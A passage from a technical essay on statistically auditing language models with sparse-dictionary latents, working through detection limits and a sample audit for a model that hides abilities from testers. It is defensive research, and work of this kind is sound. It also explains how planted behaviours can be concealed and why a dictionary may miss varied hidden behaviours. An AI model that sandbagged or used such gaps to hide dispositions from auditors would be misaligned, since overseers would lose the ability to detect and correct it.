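Templeton and colleagues used f50 to compare dictionaries, which is reasonable, but f50 is a bad basis for a safety claim. Suppose an auditor has a list of ten dangerous concepts, each with frequency f50. If the chances of the dictionary having a latent for each concept are independent, there is about a one in a thousand chance that it has latents for all ten. If each concept has frequency f95 instead, the chance is 60%. With the k fitted above, each concept's frequency would have to be about 30 times f50 for the chance to reach 95%.

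The 1/N rule only estimates f50, so an auditor who treats it as a dictionary's detection limit would be far too confident. Dictionary developers should publish both f50 and f95, because the gap between them shows how sharp the threshold is.

### How much text to search

The chance that a concept of frequency f occurs at least once in n tokens is

1 − e^(−fn)

provided that its occurrences are independent. If the concept doesn't occur, we can ask which frequencies would have made that unlikely. Setting e^(−fn) to 5% gives fn = 3.0, so at 95% confidence the frequency is below 3/n. Ten million tokens without an occurrence put it below 3 × 10⁻⁷.

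An auditor can count only a latent's firings, which may miss some occurrences of the concept. If the latent has a recall of r and never fires in n tokens, the upper bound on the concept's frequency rises from 3/n to 3/(rn), which is 5 × 10⁻⁷ for ten million tokens and a recall of 60%. If the dictionary has no latent for the concept, the absence of firings sets no bound.

Occurrences also cluster within conversations. A model that hides an ability may represent this on many tokens of the same conversation, so the independent units are conversations. Ten million tokens make up 5,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, and finding no occurrences in them shows only that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about one conversation in 1,700. Ruling out a rate of one in a million conversations would take 6 billion tokens.

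### A worked audit

Suppose the auditor uses the dictionary with the made-up curve above to search 10 million tokens of chat for a latent about hiding abilities from testers. The table gives her chances for a concept that occurs once per million tokens in both the dictionary's training text and the chats. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Basis | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| A latent exists | Fitted curve | 97.2% |
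| It fires at least once | 60% recall, so 6 expected firings | 99.8% |
| A reader recognises it | 185 of 200 known positives | 92.5% |
| Whole search | Product of the three | 89.7% |

The search has no f95 because one reader misses 7.5% of the latents that fire, however common the concept is. A larger dictionary or more text would not change that. Suppose she adds a second reader, and together they recognise 199 of the 200 known positives. The whole search then succeeds 96.5% of the time at this frequency, and its f95 is about 8 × 10⁻⁷. A more cautious estimate, using the lower edge of the fitted curve's 95% band, is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1.5 occurrences per million tokens.

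She should not rely on the product alone. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) studies a similar problem, which is how to tell whether a model saw test questions during training. Its formula underestimated the sample size an audit needs in all nine cases that passed its checks, giving 54% to 86% of the true requirement. Simulating the actual test gave safer figures. The equivalent here is to run the whole search, including the readers, on a new set of planted concepts.

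If the search finds nothing, and the readers also reported none of 60 invented concepts, she could write:

> The audit team searched this dictionary for a latent about hiding abilities from testers and found none. The search used 10 million tokens of chat and the attached match rule. In tests on planted concepts, the same search succeeded at least 95% of the time when a concept occurred more than 1.5 times per million tokens in both the dictionary's training text and the searched text. It gave no false alarms on 60 invented concepts, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 5%. The team cannot rule out a rarer concept, one that the model represents only in other layers, or one that differs in kind from the planted concepts. The team draws no conclusion about how often the model hides its abilities.

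This is much less satisfying than "we found no sign of deception", but someone else can check it. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* reports that none of the dataset-level methods it reviews comes with a statement of how much contamination it had the power to detect. The last two sentences of the statement are needed because a measurement holds only for the conditions under which it was made, as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for behavioural tests.

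### Are planted concepts like natural ones?

Planted concepts may be easier to find than natural ones. Training documents about an invented town, for example, tend to repeat the same few facts, so the model may represent the town unusually strongly. Planted behaviours can also be harder to find, because a model can be trained to conceal them, whereas a model that picked up a habit by accident has had no such training. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, had a language model rewrite some of their training replies to remove even indirect references to the planted behaviour, changing the subject if necessary.

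The best reply is to run natural concepts with known counts through the same search at the same frequencies and compare the two detection curves. If the curves agree, the planted series is probably a fair guide. If they don't, the makers should report the higher f95, though it would be better to give no limit if the curves differ badly. The contamination audit similarly gives no result when its calibration fails to carry over. The makers should also plant concepts in several ways, since Szablewski and colleagues found that the training method strongly affects how easy a habit is to read. It is worth checking how strongly the model represents each concept, because a latent's value in training depends on strength as well as frequency.

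This doesn't remove the worry entirely, because a real disposition could differ from every natural and planted concept in the series, and an auditor can't sample undiscovered dispositions.

### Do limits for words carry over to dispositions?

This objection is harder to answer. A town has a name, and the same few tokens bring it up every time, whereas a model could hide an ability in any number of ways. Ma and colleagues give a simple model of why that matters. Suppose a behaviour always comes with one fixed cue, while the rest of it varies from case to case over m directions. If the varying part has a typical size b in total, each direction gets only about b/√m. Once that is well below λ/2, the strength at which a latent starts to pay for its sparsity penalty, hardly any of the varying part survives. With u = λ√m / (2b), they prove that the surviving share of its squared length is at most

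√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u

With λ = 0.4b, this is about 5% for 100 directions and less than 0.01% for 400. The dictionary represents the cue but not the behaviour, and making the behaviour more common doesn't help. This result assumes an idealised dictionary with one latent for each of these directions, so it shows how a dictionary could miss the behaviour, but not how often that happens.

The direct approach is to run the graded series on behaviours. This takes fewer models than it may seem, because one model can hold many behaviours. The model in Anthropic's hidden-objective audit learned about 52 biases, so four or five models might be enough for 200 planted behaviours. Blanks with matching vocabulary would show whether the search had found the behaviour or only its cue.

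Until someone does this, a limit measured on words is still useful for rejecting audits. If a search misses half of all named towns at some frequency, an auditor has little reason to trust it on a behaviour that is equally rare and has no name. The toxic persona latent suggests an exception for behaviours that affect whole passages, but an auditor relying on that exception should have to show that it applies to the behaviour she is looking for.
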